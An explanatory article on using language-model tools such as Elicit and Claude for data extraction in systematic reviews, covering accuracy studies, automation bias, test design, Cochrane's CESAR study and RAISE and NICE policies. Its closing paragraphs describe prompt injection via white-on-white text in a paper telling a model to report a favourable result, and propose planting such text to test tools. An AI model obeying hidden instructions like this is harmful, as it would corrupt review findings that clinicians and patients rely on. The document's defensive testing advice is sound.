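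*Evaluating the AI tool Elicit as a semi automated second reviewer* (2025) compared Elicit, a commercial research assistant, with human extractors on 602 items from 43 studies. Elicit extracted 81.4% of the items correctly and the humans 86.7%. The researchers report that this difference, about 32 more errors for Elicit, was not statistically significant, but that does not show that the two are equally accurate. Elicit's accuracy may be acceptable for a second extractor, but would be more concerning if nobody checked its output.

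The safeguard of independent double extraction disappears if both reviewers start from the same suggestion. In the system that Kosuri and colleagues built, two reviewers complete the same form without seeing each other's answers, but the model has already filled it in for both of them. If both accept the same wrong value, the person who settles disagreements never sees the error, and their agreement rate looks excellent. The reviewers have verified one extraction twice, so a team shouldn't report this as independent double extraction.

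### Elicit against human extractors

The company Elicit cites a preprint of a randomised noninferiority trial in which its tool's hallucination rate of 1.0% matched that of experienced human reviewers across 5,100 data points. A noninferiority trial tests whether one method is worse than another by more than a margin the researchers chose in advance, so a noticeably worse tool can pass if the margin is generous. Elicit's announcement doesn't give the margin, the trial's funding or its definition of hallucination. Without that definition, readers can't compare the 1.0% hallucination rate with the 9.0% in Gartlehner's study, which also counts omissions.

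The company also worked with the drug company Pfizer on a comparison with Cochrane reviews, *Evaluating AI assisted systematic literature review* (2026), which reports an extraction accuracy of 95.6%.

Outside researchers have found more to correct. *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* (Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) compared Elicit with one person's extraction of seven items from each of 20 trials. Elicit's answers contradicted or otherwise deviated from the person's in only 4.3% of cases and contained more information in 29.3%. But 19 of its 20 answers on the intervention's effects, which a meta-analysis depends on, only partly matched the person's.

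In *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews*, Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) tested Elicit on papers from seven reviews in the environmental and life sciences. They refined 90 prompts on eight papers per review, and 70 exceeded 87% accuracy. Accuracy tended to be lower on eight new papers per review. A team that measures accuracy on the papers it used to write its prompts will therefore expect too few errors on new papers.

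When Lagisz and colleagues repeated the extraction in Elicit from different user accounts, 90% of the values matched, but only 46% of the supporting quotations and 30% of the stated reasons did. In Elicit's high-accuracy mode, 77% of the values, 10% of the quotations and none of the reasons matched. Two people verifying the same value may therefore be reading different evidence for it, so a team should save the quotation its verifier checked. Lagisz and colleagues conclude that Elicit can't replace human extractors and may work best as a second reviewer. It also helped them find eight errors in their own data, affecting fewer than 1% of the items.

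### A person extracts and a model checks

In the third arrangement, the LLM's only role is to find errors in human work. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025) tried this in a scoping review, a type of review that maps the research on a broad topic. The model received the human extraction and suggested corrections. It found no major errors and few minor ones.

The model found no major errors, but this is reassuring only if it would have found any that existed, and nobody had planted errors to test that. It proposed 38 additional excerpts for the papers' key findings, and the researchers thought eight of them might add something. Most of the rest were duplicates, but four were not from the paper in question. Two of these came from other papers, and two came from the human extraction that the model was supposed to be checking. In a second batch, where the model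 commented on every item, it suggested fewer but more relevant corrections and no excerpts from outside the paper.

If the model extracts the data before it receives the human table, it can't copy from the table, but the third arrangement is then much the same as using the model as a second extractor.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion and disregard evidence against it. Most of the experiments come from medicine and aviation, so its strength among people who check extracted data can only be inferred for now.

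*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

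I would expect a smaller effect when someone checks a number.

A radiologist reading a mammogram has to judge an image, while a verifier can look up a table cell and see that it is under the heading "twelve months". Checking a risk-of-bias rating is more like reading a mammogram, because no cell in the paper gives the answer. Checking a misattributed value is also more like this when the value comes with a convincing quotation, because the quotation gives the verifier a reason to stop looking.

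People also skip checks. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (2026), a survey of healthcare professionals who use AI to draft clinical documents, the average respondent verified 70% of the drafted content. Verification was lower among respondents who trusted the tools more and higher among those who had encountered errors before. The survey results don't show whether respondents were careless or were sensibly concentrating on the risky passages.

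*Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, cites earlier research in which people who had experienced a system's errors during training checked its output more afterwards. A review team can similarly give verifiers a few practice papers with known errors in the model's output. The share of errors they catch would also be a direct estimate of how well verification works, which Gartlehner's comparison can't provide. Such practice probably matters more as models improve. If a model gets 1% of values wrong, a verifier checks about 99 correct values for every wrong one, which makes it hard to stay suspicious.

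Despite automation bias, people can make fewer errors with software's help than without it. *The Smart Data Extractor, a Clinician Friendly Solution* (2023) tested software that fills in forms from hospital records and displays the relevant passage beside each answer. Forms that people completed with its help had 46 errors in total, compared with 163 in forms they completed by hand, and took about half as long. Each patient had more than 100 documents on average, so people working without the software could easily miss something. A scientific paper is much shorter than these records, so the gain may be smaller.

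### Noticing what is absent

Wrong values are easier to catch than omissions because the verifier has something to check. If the model returns 34, for example, the verifier can find 34 in the table, see from the heading that it is the wrong value, and correct the entry. A blank field has no quotation to look up, so confirming that the paper doesn't report the item takes as much searching as extracting it would. Missing rows are even harder to notice because the form doesn't show a gap.

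The results from Gartlehner and colleagues fit this, as verification left far more gaps than wrong values. Their recall and precision imply that for every 1,000 items the reviews needed, the verified tables had 894 right, about 7 wrong and roughly 100 missing. The human-only tables were similar, with about 10 wrong and 125 missing, so the omissions are not evidence of automation bias in particular. People also overlook items when no model has extracted the data first.

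*Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, the orthopaedic test of GPT-5.2 and Gemini, is more optimistic and describes omissions as easy to fill in during human verification. Most of its omissions were missing ranges and similar details, which are easy to fill in because the verifier is already looking at the right sentence. A six-month result that the model never mentioned is harder to catch, because no extracted value leads the verifier to it.

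Verifiers can catch missing rows by listing the groups, outcomes and time points that the paper reports before they open the model's table, and then checking that the table has a row for each. This takes a few minutes.

### When checking costs as much as extracting

Kasireddy, Chow and colleagues report in *Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation* that extraction from each cancer paper took 4.5 minutes for the model alone, 64.5 minutes for the model with people, and about 240 minutes for people alone. The human part of the hybrid method therefore took about an hour per paper. The hybrid method still saved nearly three hours per paper compared with people alone, but the model's speed accounted for almost none of that saving.

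The time a verifier saves depends on how many fields the model fills in and whether it supplies useful quotations. Suppose a form has 100 fields, finding an item in the paper takes two minutes, and confirming a value with a good quotation takes 30 seconds. Manual extraction would take 200 minutes. If the model fills in 80 fields and leaves 20 blank, checking takes 40 minutes for the values and another 40 for the blanks, or 80 in total. With 60 blanks, checking takes 140 minutes. If the quotations are missing or useless, the verifier has to find every item in the paper and saves no time.

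A wrong value takes 30 seconds to reject and two minutes to replace, so checking the filled fields would take as long as extracting them only if three quarters of the values were wrong. Surplus rows take more time to sort. The verifier may also need to read most of the paper to understand which group is which, even with a quotation.

*Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* (Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of time savings, provides little evidence about human verification. Five experienced reviewers in Japan completed forms about articles on mpox, an infectious disease. They did 20 tasks in total, and each reviewer did some with a summary from OpenAI's o3 model and some without. Tasks took an average of 27.5 minutes with the summary and 34.5 without. After adjusting for the reviewer and the article, the researchers estimated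 a saving of 7.9 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 minutes slower to 17.3 minutes faster. They scored accuracy at 100% in both conditions.

Challener and O’Horo (2026), in *Comment on “Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System”*, object that a reader could fill in all the model's fields, such as theme, time and place, from an abstract. No field covered quantitative results. The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each PDF, which cut off part or all of the results section in both of the original studies in the published data. The other two articles were narrative reviews with no results section.

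Their most damaging criticism is that the trial reported perfect accuracy despite errors in a summary. One participant wrote that a study's enrolment started in April 2022, but the study's title says August. The same participant reported 309 vaccinated patients, but 309 was the number of people in the case group. The trial scored this summary as accurate, so its measure can't show that accuracy was maintained.

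The time saving is also doubtful. One participant summarised the same article twice, taking 58 minutes without AI and 36 minutes with it 11 days later, but may have been faster the second time because they remembered the article. The summaries were in Japanese, the participants' native language, while the papers were in English, so some of the benefit may have come from translation. Ishikane and colleagues urge caution about the result because the trial was small.

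When full checking takes too long, a team can check only part of the output. *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice* (2026) recommends this for Quicker, an AI system that helps to write medical guidelines, because rechecking everything would cancel the time saved. Reviewers would focus on the primary outcomes and main effect estimates of the most influential trials, and on borderline decisions about which studies to include. The choice of items matters because only about 72% of the numbers Quicker extracted were correct. At that rate, randomly checking 20 of 100 numbers would catch about 6 of the 28 errors.

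It is safer for a person to extract the event counts for a review's main meta-analysis before seeing the model's answers. There are usually only a few per trial, so this takes little time. Checking the model's answers suits the longer list of study characteristics better, because a good quotation usually shows whether an answer is right and a mistake is less likely to change the result.

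## Deciding whether a tool is good enough for a review

An average error rate is a poor basis for deciding whether a model is accurate enough to do any part of the extraction, because one wrong number can change a review's conclusion, while many other errors don't affect it.

### One wrong number in a meta-analysis

Suppose four trials of a painkiller each have 100 people in the treated group and 100 in the placebo group. The standard deviation, which measures how much people's pain scores vary, is 10 in every group. In the first trial, the treated group does 5 points better than the placebo group. The other three trials find no difference.

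A fixed-effect meta-analysis assumes that every trial estimates the same true effect, and it gives more weight to more precise trials. The calculation has four steps:

1. The variance of each trial's difference is 10²/100 + 10²/100 = 2.
2. A trial's weight is 1 divided by its variance, so each trial has a weight of 0.5 and the total is 2.
3. The pooled difference is the weighted average, (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0) / 2 = 1.25.
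4. The standard error of the pooled difference is 1 divided by the square root of the total weight, or 0.71. The 95% interval is 1.25 ± 1.96 × 0.71, which runs from −0.14 to 2.64.

The interval includes zero, so these trials don't establish that the painkiller works.

Some papers report a standard error for each group instead of the standard deviation. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people in the group, which here is 10/√100 = 1. If a tool enters this 1 as the standard deviation for both groups of the first trial, the trial's variance becomes 1²/100 + 1²/100 = 0.02, and its weight rises a hundredfold, from 0.5 to 50. The pooled difference becomes (50 × 5) / 51.5 = 4.85, with an interval from 4.58 to 5.13. The review would report a clear benefit that comes almost entirely from one trial.

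The analysis uses a mean, a standard deviation and a number of people for each of eight groups, or 24 numbers in all. The tool got 22 of them right (92%), but its two errors reversed the conclusion. Another tool that recorded 99 people instead of 100 in every group would get eight numbers wrong and score only 67%, but the pooled result and its interval would stay the same to two decimal places. Someone choosing between the tools by accuracy would therefore pick the first.

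People make similar mistakes. One of the 21 human errors found in Gartlehner's pilot was a standard deviation of 11.1 recorded as 1.1. The error was minor because the figure described how long patients had been ill. The same mistake in an outcome's standard deviations for both groups would have raised the trial's weight in a meta-analysis about a hundredfold.

A random-effects model is less sensitive to this error when the trials disagree. It allows the true effect to differ between trials, estimates that variance, and adds it to each trial's own variance before calculating the weights. The table uses restricted maximum likelihood, a standard way to estimate the between-trial variance.

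| First trial's data | Model | First trial's share of the weight | Pooled difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Fixed-effect | 25% | 1.25 | −0.14 to 2.64 |
| Correct | Random-effects | 25% | 1.25 | −1.20 to 3.70 |
| Standard error entered | Fixed-effect | 97% | 4.85 | 4.58 to 5.13 |
| Standard error entered | Random-effects | 30% | 1.51 | −1.25 to 4.28 |

With the error, the estimated between-trial variance is about 6.6. Adding this to 0.02 for the first trial and to 2 for each of the others makes the four weights fairly similar.

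A random-effects model doesn't provide this protection when the trials agree. If the four differences were 2, 1, 1 and 1, the estimated between-trial variance would be zero and both models would give the same answer. The correct result would again be 1.25 (−0.14 to 2.64), and the error would change it to 1.97 (1.70 to 2.24). Reviewers therefore still need correct standard deviations when they use the updated random-effects methods that Cochrane has required in new submissions since July 2026 (Cochrane, *Welcome to the Author Digest, April 2026*, 2026).

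### Designing a test

The test papers should resemble the papers in the review. If the review's trials report several scales at several time points, a test on trials with one outcome each will overstate the tool's accuracy. If the review includes scanned papers or papers that leave some fields unanswered, the test should include them too. The team should also score the numbers that enter the meta-analysis separately, or correct answers on hundreds of easy fields, such as country and year, will hide errors in those numbers.

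The team should finalize its prompts before the test. It can divide the papers into two sets, revise the prompts on one set as often as it likes, and then run the final version once on the other. If a disappointing result leads the team to change a prompt, it needs new test papers, because it has adapted the prompt to the old ones. The team should assign whole papers, not individual items, to each set. Otherwise, a hint written for a confusing table in one paper will also help with any test items from that table.

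A tool's test score can be misleading if the model has already seen the test papers. Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, compare this to two medical students, one who scored 95% on an exam after getting a leaked copy a week before, and another who scored 68% without one. The first student's mark is higher, but it is a worse guide to what the student knows. Where possible, the test papers should be newer than the model's training data, so that the model can't have memorized them.

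The reference standard needs checking too. When the tool and the human data differ, someone should go back to the paper, preferably without knowing which answer came from the tool. But correcting only the disagreements favours the tool. Suppose people got 20 of 200 items wrong, and the tool got 15 of these right but gave the same wrong answer for the other five. The check will correct the 15 and miss the five, so the tool's five wrong answers will be counted as correct. Rechecking a random sample of the items on which the tool and the human data agree gives an estimate of how many shared errors remain.

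The team also has to grade errors by their consequences. Gartlehner's April 2026 slides, *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, add two grades below major errors. A moderate error may affect how people interpret the data but doesn't lead to a wrong conclusion. An inconsequential difference most likely affects neither the interpretation nor the conclusion. For numbers in a meta-analysis, the team can grade an error by running the analysis once with the tool's value and once with the correct one. In the painkiller example, the wrong standard deviations are a major error and the 99s are inconsequential.

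Under this method of grading, a tool's rate of major errors depends partly on the size of the reviews in the test. An error that changes nothing in a meta-analysis of 40 trials might reverse the result of a meta-analysis of four. A team with few trials should therefore be wary of a low rate measured on a large review.

### How many items a test needs

A tool that makes no major errors in a short test may still make them occasionally. If the true error rate is p and the items are independent, the chance of no errors in n items is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/n when p is small. If a tool makes no major errors in 30 items, the upper limit is therefore about 10%. Showing that the rate is below 2.5% takes about 120 items with no major errors.

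A test that allows no errors will reject many good tools. If a tool's true rate of major errors is 1%, its chance of completing 120 items without one is only 30%. A longer test can allow a few errors and still show that the rate is below 2.5%.

| Major errors allowed | Items needed | Chance that a tool with a true rate of 1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 30% |
| 1 | 190 | 43% |
| 2 | 250 | 54% |
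| 3 | 310 | 62% |

The team has to choose the row before the test. If it plans for 120 items, finds one error and then extends the test to 190, it gives the tool a second chance that the calculation doesn't allow for.

Errors also tend to cluster within papers. The usual correction multiplies the required number of items by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of items per paper and r is the correlation between errors within a paper. With ten items per paper and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8, so the team needs 336 items instead of 120, drawn from 34 papers. With 30 items per paper, the multiplier is 6.8, and the team needs 816 items from 28 papers. Tripling the items per paper saves only six papers, so adding papers helps much more than checking more items in each one.

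By this standard, many published tests are too small to reveal much about major errors. The test on five insomnia trials and the pilot with ten trial reports could show that a tool was bad, but neither had enough papers to show that major errors were rare.

### Safeguards missing from published tests

Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, examined how researchers test these tools. They searched nine databases up to 1 December 2025 and found 229 studies that compared language models with a reference standard on 440 review tasks, such as screening and data extraction.

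For all but one of the 440 tasks (99.8%), the study did not report locking the test set before tuning the prompts. Some researchers probably kept their test papers separate from the papers they used for development and didn't mention it. But a reader can't tell which ones did, so most published accuracy figures may be somewhat too high for new papers. Accuracy dropped when Lagisz and colleagues tried their Elicit prompts on new papers, which suggests that the problem is real.

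Other basic information was often missing. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means complete reporting, the studies averaged 0.52 overall, 0.30 for details of the model and 0.12 for information about the study's protocol. Nobody can repeat the test without knowing the model's version and settings. And without a protocol written in advance, the researchers may have tried several ways of scoring and reported the best one.

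Lai and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be low in 60.6% of their assessments of the studies' methods, which seems generous given these gaps. They used a checklist adapted from one for studies of diagnostic tests, and a good rating on it evidently doesn't guarantee that the test papers stayed separate.

The researchers who ran the tests claimed that the model did better than a comparator on 64.8% of the tasks and was ready for practical use on 47.5%, but they qualified nearly all the claims of readiness. A qualified claim can still mislead a team that reads only the accuracy figure, so the team should also look for the number of papers, when the researchers fixed the prompts and the exact version of the model. If these are missing, the figure is a reason to try the tool but not to rely on it.

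### Cochrane's test of tools in working reviews

Many reviewers adopted automation without good evidence of how well it worked. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of 253 people who produce reviews, health technology assessments or guidelines. Of these, 89% had used an automation tool, most often for screening. Respondents had often given up on tools, and the biggest barrier was not knowing enough about how well a tool performed.

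Cochrane is trying to fill this gap with a study that compares human, semi-automated and fully automated methods in 10 to 15 review updates. *Cochrane evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026), the study's protocol, describes an adaptive platform study within reviews, which compares ways of doing a task inside reviews that are under way. "Platform" means that several tools share one comparison group, and "adaptive" means that the researchers can drop a poor tool or add a new one without starting again. Clinical researchers used adaptive platform trials to compare treatments quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic.

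Two trained researchers, working independently, serve as the comparison group for screening abstracts, screening full papers and extracting data. The study team plans to assign the tools to the reviews at random and run each fully automated task ten times within a day to measure how much the results vary. These repeated runs will show random variation, but not the changes that occur when a company replaces the underlying model months later.

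The most useful part of CESAR may be its analysis of the consequences of errors. Gartlehner writes in *What makes Cochrane’s new AI study innovative?* that many people consider AI acceptable as long as it doesn't affect a review's conclusions, but that nobody has measured how often it does. CESAR will follow errors through to the meta-analyses and the ratings of how certain the evidence is, so an error like the one in the painkiller example would count for far more than the eight harmless ones.

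Cochrane received 48 submissions and chose two commercial tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, with five others in reserve. It stresses that this is not an endorsement. Besides considering accuracy, Cochrane preferred tools that could do both screening and extraction, so that authors would not have to learn several systems. It also scored how well each tool followed RAISE, a set of recommendations for using AI responsibly in evidence synthesis. Nested Knowledge scored highest of the nine tools, with 8 out of 10. Laser AI scored 6, below four tools that were not chosen for the first round.

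Gartlehner discloses a possible conflict of interest. He works for RTI International, which partners with Nested Knowledge and invested in it in 2024, though he has no personal ties to either company. The randomisation and published stopping rules limit how much this could influence the result, but independent replication would still be worthwhile.

### When CESAR stops testing a tool

The researchers needed stopping rules, but the field has no agreed definition of "good enough". They took most of their accuracy thresholds from a survey of what people expect of AI in evidence synthesis. The limits for major errors came from the 2025 comparison between human teams and Claude plus a verifier. CESAR stops testing a tool that fails either rule for any of these measures.

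| Measure | Stop if the observed value is | Stop if the upper 95% limit is |
|---|---|---|
| Recall in screening | Below 80% | Below 95% |
| Specificity in full-text screening (share of ineligible papers correctly rejected) | Below 50% | Below 60% |
| Recall in data extraction | Below 90% | Below 98% |
| Major errors in data extraction | Above 3% | Above 2.5% |

The observed value only has to reach a minimum that a quarter of the survey's respondents would have accepted. The rule about the upper limit is more demanding and gets stricter as data accumulate. Suppose a tool extracts 96% of the needed items correctly. After 100 items, its upper limit is still above 98%, so it stays in the study. After 1,000 items, the upper limit is about 97%, and the researchers drop it. With enough data, a tool needs a recall close to 98% to stay in the study.

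Human teams may not reach this standard. In the 2025 comparison, recall was below 90% for people working alone and for Claude with a verifier, so both would fail if CESAR measures recall the same way. The survey's respondents may have expected more of software than two careful people achieve, or may not have known how much people miss. A strict standard makes sense for a tool that works without supervision, but when a tool only has to match a human team, it could rule out one that would improve the average review.

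The rule for major errors can be read in two ways. In the slides, the 2.5% limit applies to the upper end of the confidence interval, but the stated reasoning is that a tool should be rejected if even its most optimistic estimate isn't good enough. That estimate is the upper end of the interval for recall but the lower end for errors. Suppose a tool makes 20 major errors in 1,000 items, a rate of 2.0% with an interval from about 1.3% to 3.1%. It fails if the limit applies to the upper end and passes if it applies to the lower end. The researchers probably mean the lower end. Using the upper end would make the 3% rule redundant, because any tool with an observed rate above 3% would also have an upper limit above 2.5%.

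If the upper end of the interval counted, even a tool with no errors would fail until it had completed more than 100 items. If the lower end counts, passing shows only that the data don't yet prove the tool's error rate is above 2.5%, not that it is below.

CESAR had no published results by early December 2026. Cochrane had planned interim analyses for the middle of the year and in September still expected findings before the end of the year. The findings will probably be more useful for identifying bad tools than for confirming good ones. With two tools and at most 15 reviews, each tool may be used on only seven or eight. The reviews are also a convenience sample, and the researchers describe their analysis as exploratory.

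### What four review organisations require

In November 2025, four organisations that publish evidence syntheses issued a joint position statement on AI (Flemyng et al., 2025): Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (social policy), JBI (health care) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. The statement permits AI if authors can demonstrate that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of their review. Authors should explain their decision to use it in the protocol, before the work starts.

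Review authors are responsible for the content, methods and findings of their review, including the decision to use AI and its effects. They are responsible for a wrong standard deviation whether the software or an assistant made the error. The statement also says that people should oversee any use of AI, but it doesn't say how much of the output they have to check.

Authors must disclose any AI that makes or suggests a judgement. This covers decisions about which studies are eligible, data extraction, risk-of-bias ratings, synthesis, ratings of certainty and the drafting of summaries. Help with spelling or grammar generally needs no mention. A disclosure should give:

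- the tool's name and version, and the date of use
- what the authors used it for, and any changes they made to it
- evidence that it works for this kind of review, and how they checked its output
- the authors' financial and other interests in the tool, and who funded it
- its limitations, with their possible effect on the review

Under the statement, authors should also publish their prompts, the tool's outputs and any code where practical. Another team could then check the extracted values against the papers even if the company had withdrawn the model.

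The organisations also ask developers to publish a clear account of how a tool works and its terms of use, full reports of how they trained and tested it, and its strengths, limitations and possible biases. The organisations have no direct power over software companies, but they do have influence, because authors will find it hard to justify using a tool if its developer publishes nothing. Authors should also look for evaluations by independent researchers.

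A company that builds on someone else's language model can't fully comply, because it may not know what was in the training data. Flemyng and Lenkewitz acknowledge this and ask reviewers what precautions they would take if they used such a tool anyway.

How much error a review can tolerate depends on its purpose. Flemyng et al. give the example of rapid reviews, where one person often screens abstracts alone and has an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study. A model acting as a second reader could lower that risk, even if it is not good enough to work alone. The same model might make a full review worse if it replaced one of the two people screening.

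### Opacity and hallucination in the rules

The joint statement describes AI as having "opaque decision making and black-box predictions" and warns of fabricated outputs and hallucinations, but it sets no separate rule for either problem.

On opacity, the statement calls for information about how the tool works, how its developers tested it and where it fails. It does not require anyone to explain how the model reached a particular answer. This puts the organisations closer to those who want accurate data and a record of the source than to those who think a review needs such explanations.

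It does not define hallucination or set a maximum rate for it, and relies on testing and human checks. Researchers define the term so differently that a single threshold would be misleading. However, without one, a team could check every value or only a tenth of them and still comply, as long as it justified and reported what it did. Readers therefore need to look at the description of the checks, because "with human oversight" could mean either.

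### How RAISE turns the principles into decisions

The joint statement builds on RAISE (Responsible use of AI in Evidence SynthEsis), a set of three papers. One gives recommendations for each role, including authors, developers, methods researchers and publishers. Another covers building and evaluating tools, and the third covers choosing and using them. Cochrane's training slides list recommendations from RAISE, including that methods researchers carry out impartial evaluations and that review organisations write clear policies and monitor how their authors use AI.

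The fourth version, from March 2026, sorts uses of AI into five categories. Cochrane reproduces the definitions. The examples come from Cochrane and from Flemyng and Lenkewitz.

| Category | What a team may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable for use | Use the output directly, allowing for known limitations | An agent that explores the literature before the formal search |
| Human verification required | Use the output after a person has read and corrected it | Drafting text with a chatbot |
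| Requires validation within the review | Use the output if a test in this review shows that the tool performs well enough | Screening, data extraction and quality assessment |
| Exploratory and supplementary use | Use the output for ideas or alongside the established method | None given |
| Not acceptable for use | Nothing | None given |

Verification means that a person reads all of the tool's output, while validation means that the team measures the tool's accuracy on part of the work and may then rely on it for the rest. Validation makes sense for data extraction, because checking every value against the paper removes much of the time saved. However, the reliability of the extracted data then depends heavily on the quality of the test.

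Small reviews can't easily meet that requirement. A review of 12 trials with one continuous outcome has 72 numbers in its meta-analysis. Even if the tool extracted all 72 correctly and every item were independent, the upper limit on its rate of major errors would still be about 4%, and people would have had to extract the whole review by hand to check it. With 300 studies, reviewers could test a tool on 40 and use it for the other 260. For a small review, it is sensible either to have people extract the important numbers or to rely on tests from similar reviews. Flemyng et al. accept the justified use of a tool in a similar review as a possible basis for using it again.

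RAISE also has a checklist for deciding whether to adopt a tool. It covers the tool's purpose, the source of its training and test data, its measured performance, its documentation and legal terms, and the skills the team needs. The team can then decide to proceed, proceed with precautions, or not proceed. Flemyng and Lenkewitz suggest that a team consider stopping if nobody has published a test of the tool in a relevant field, if the only evidence comes from the developer, or if the team has no way to audit the output. A developer who doesn't answer questions is another warning sign.

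These expectations also apply to home-made tools. Cochrane's *Building and evaluating AI tools*, a training session from November 2026, covers review teams that write their own prompts as well as companies that build platforms. A reviewer who pastes papers into a chatbot with their own prompt is in effect a developer, and has no published evaluation to cite.

Reporting rules are also changing. Cochrane has added a subheading for AI use to all its reviews. According to Cochrane, researchers are updating PRISMA 2020, the standard checklist for reporting systematic reviews, to cover AI tools. The US National Academies are revising their standards for systematic reviews. Their April 2026 session on validating AI tools, listed in their *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow* (2026), included CESAR and both of its first tools.

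### Where NICE differs

NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, published its position earlier, in *Use of AI in evidence generation* (2024). The document applies to evidence that drug companies and others submit to NICE, including systematic reviews, economic models and analyses of patient records. It agrees with the joint statement on the main points. The organisation that submits the evidence remains accountable for it, must declare and justify any use of AI, and should present the results of careful validation.

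NICE is stricter about opacity than the joint statement. If a more explainable and more common method could be robust, NICE wants to see that method first, with the less transparent one as a supplement. It also suggests using tools that help explain AI methods, where they exist. The joint statement sets no such order and allows authors to use an opaque tool on its own if they can show that it works.

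NICE's preference makes more sense for analyses that nobody can check against a source, such as a machine-learning estimate of how well a drug works, than for a copied number, which anyone can look up in the paper. NICE singles out such estimates as a higher-risk use, but it doesn't distinguish them from copied numbers when it states the preference. It does, however, describe data extraction with language models as less well established than using them to search and screen.

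NICE also says that AI should augment rather than replace human involvement. RAISE seems to allow AI a larger role. In a worked example on screening, Flemyng and Lenkewitz consider letting a tool make the decisions if its performance is acceptable, with disagreements flagged and every decision open to audit.

NICE's statement covers prompt injection, a security risk that the joint statement leaves out, but doesn't mention hallucination. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document to change what a model does with it. For example, a paper could contain white text on a white background telling the model to report a favourable result. NICE asks for evidence that the submitting organisation has guarded against such attacks. An accuracy test on ordinary papers would not reveal this weakness, so a team would have to plant an instruction in a test paper and check whether its tool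 follows it.
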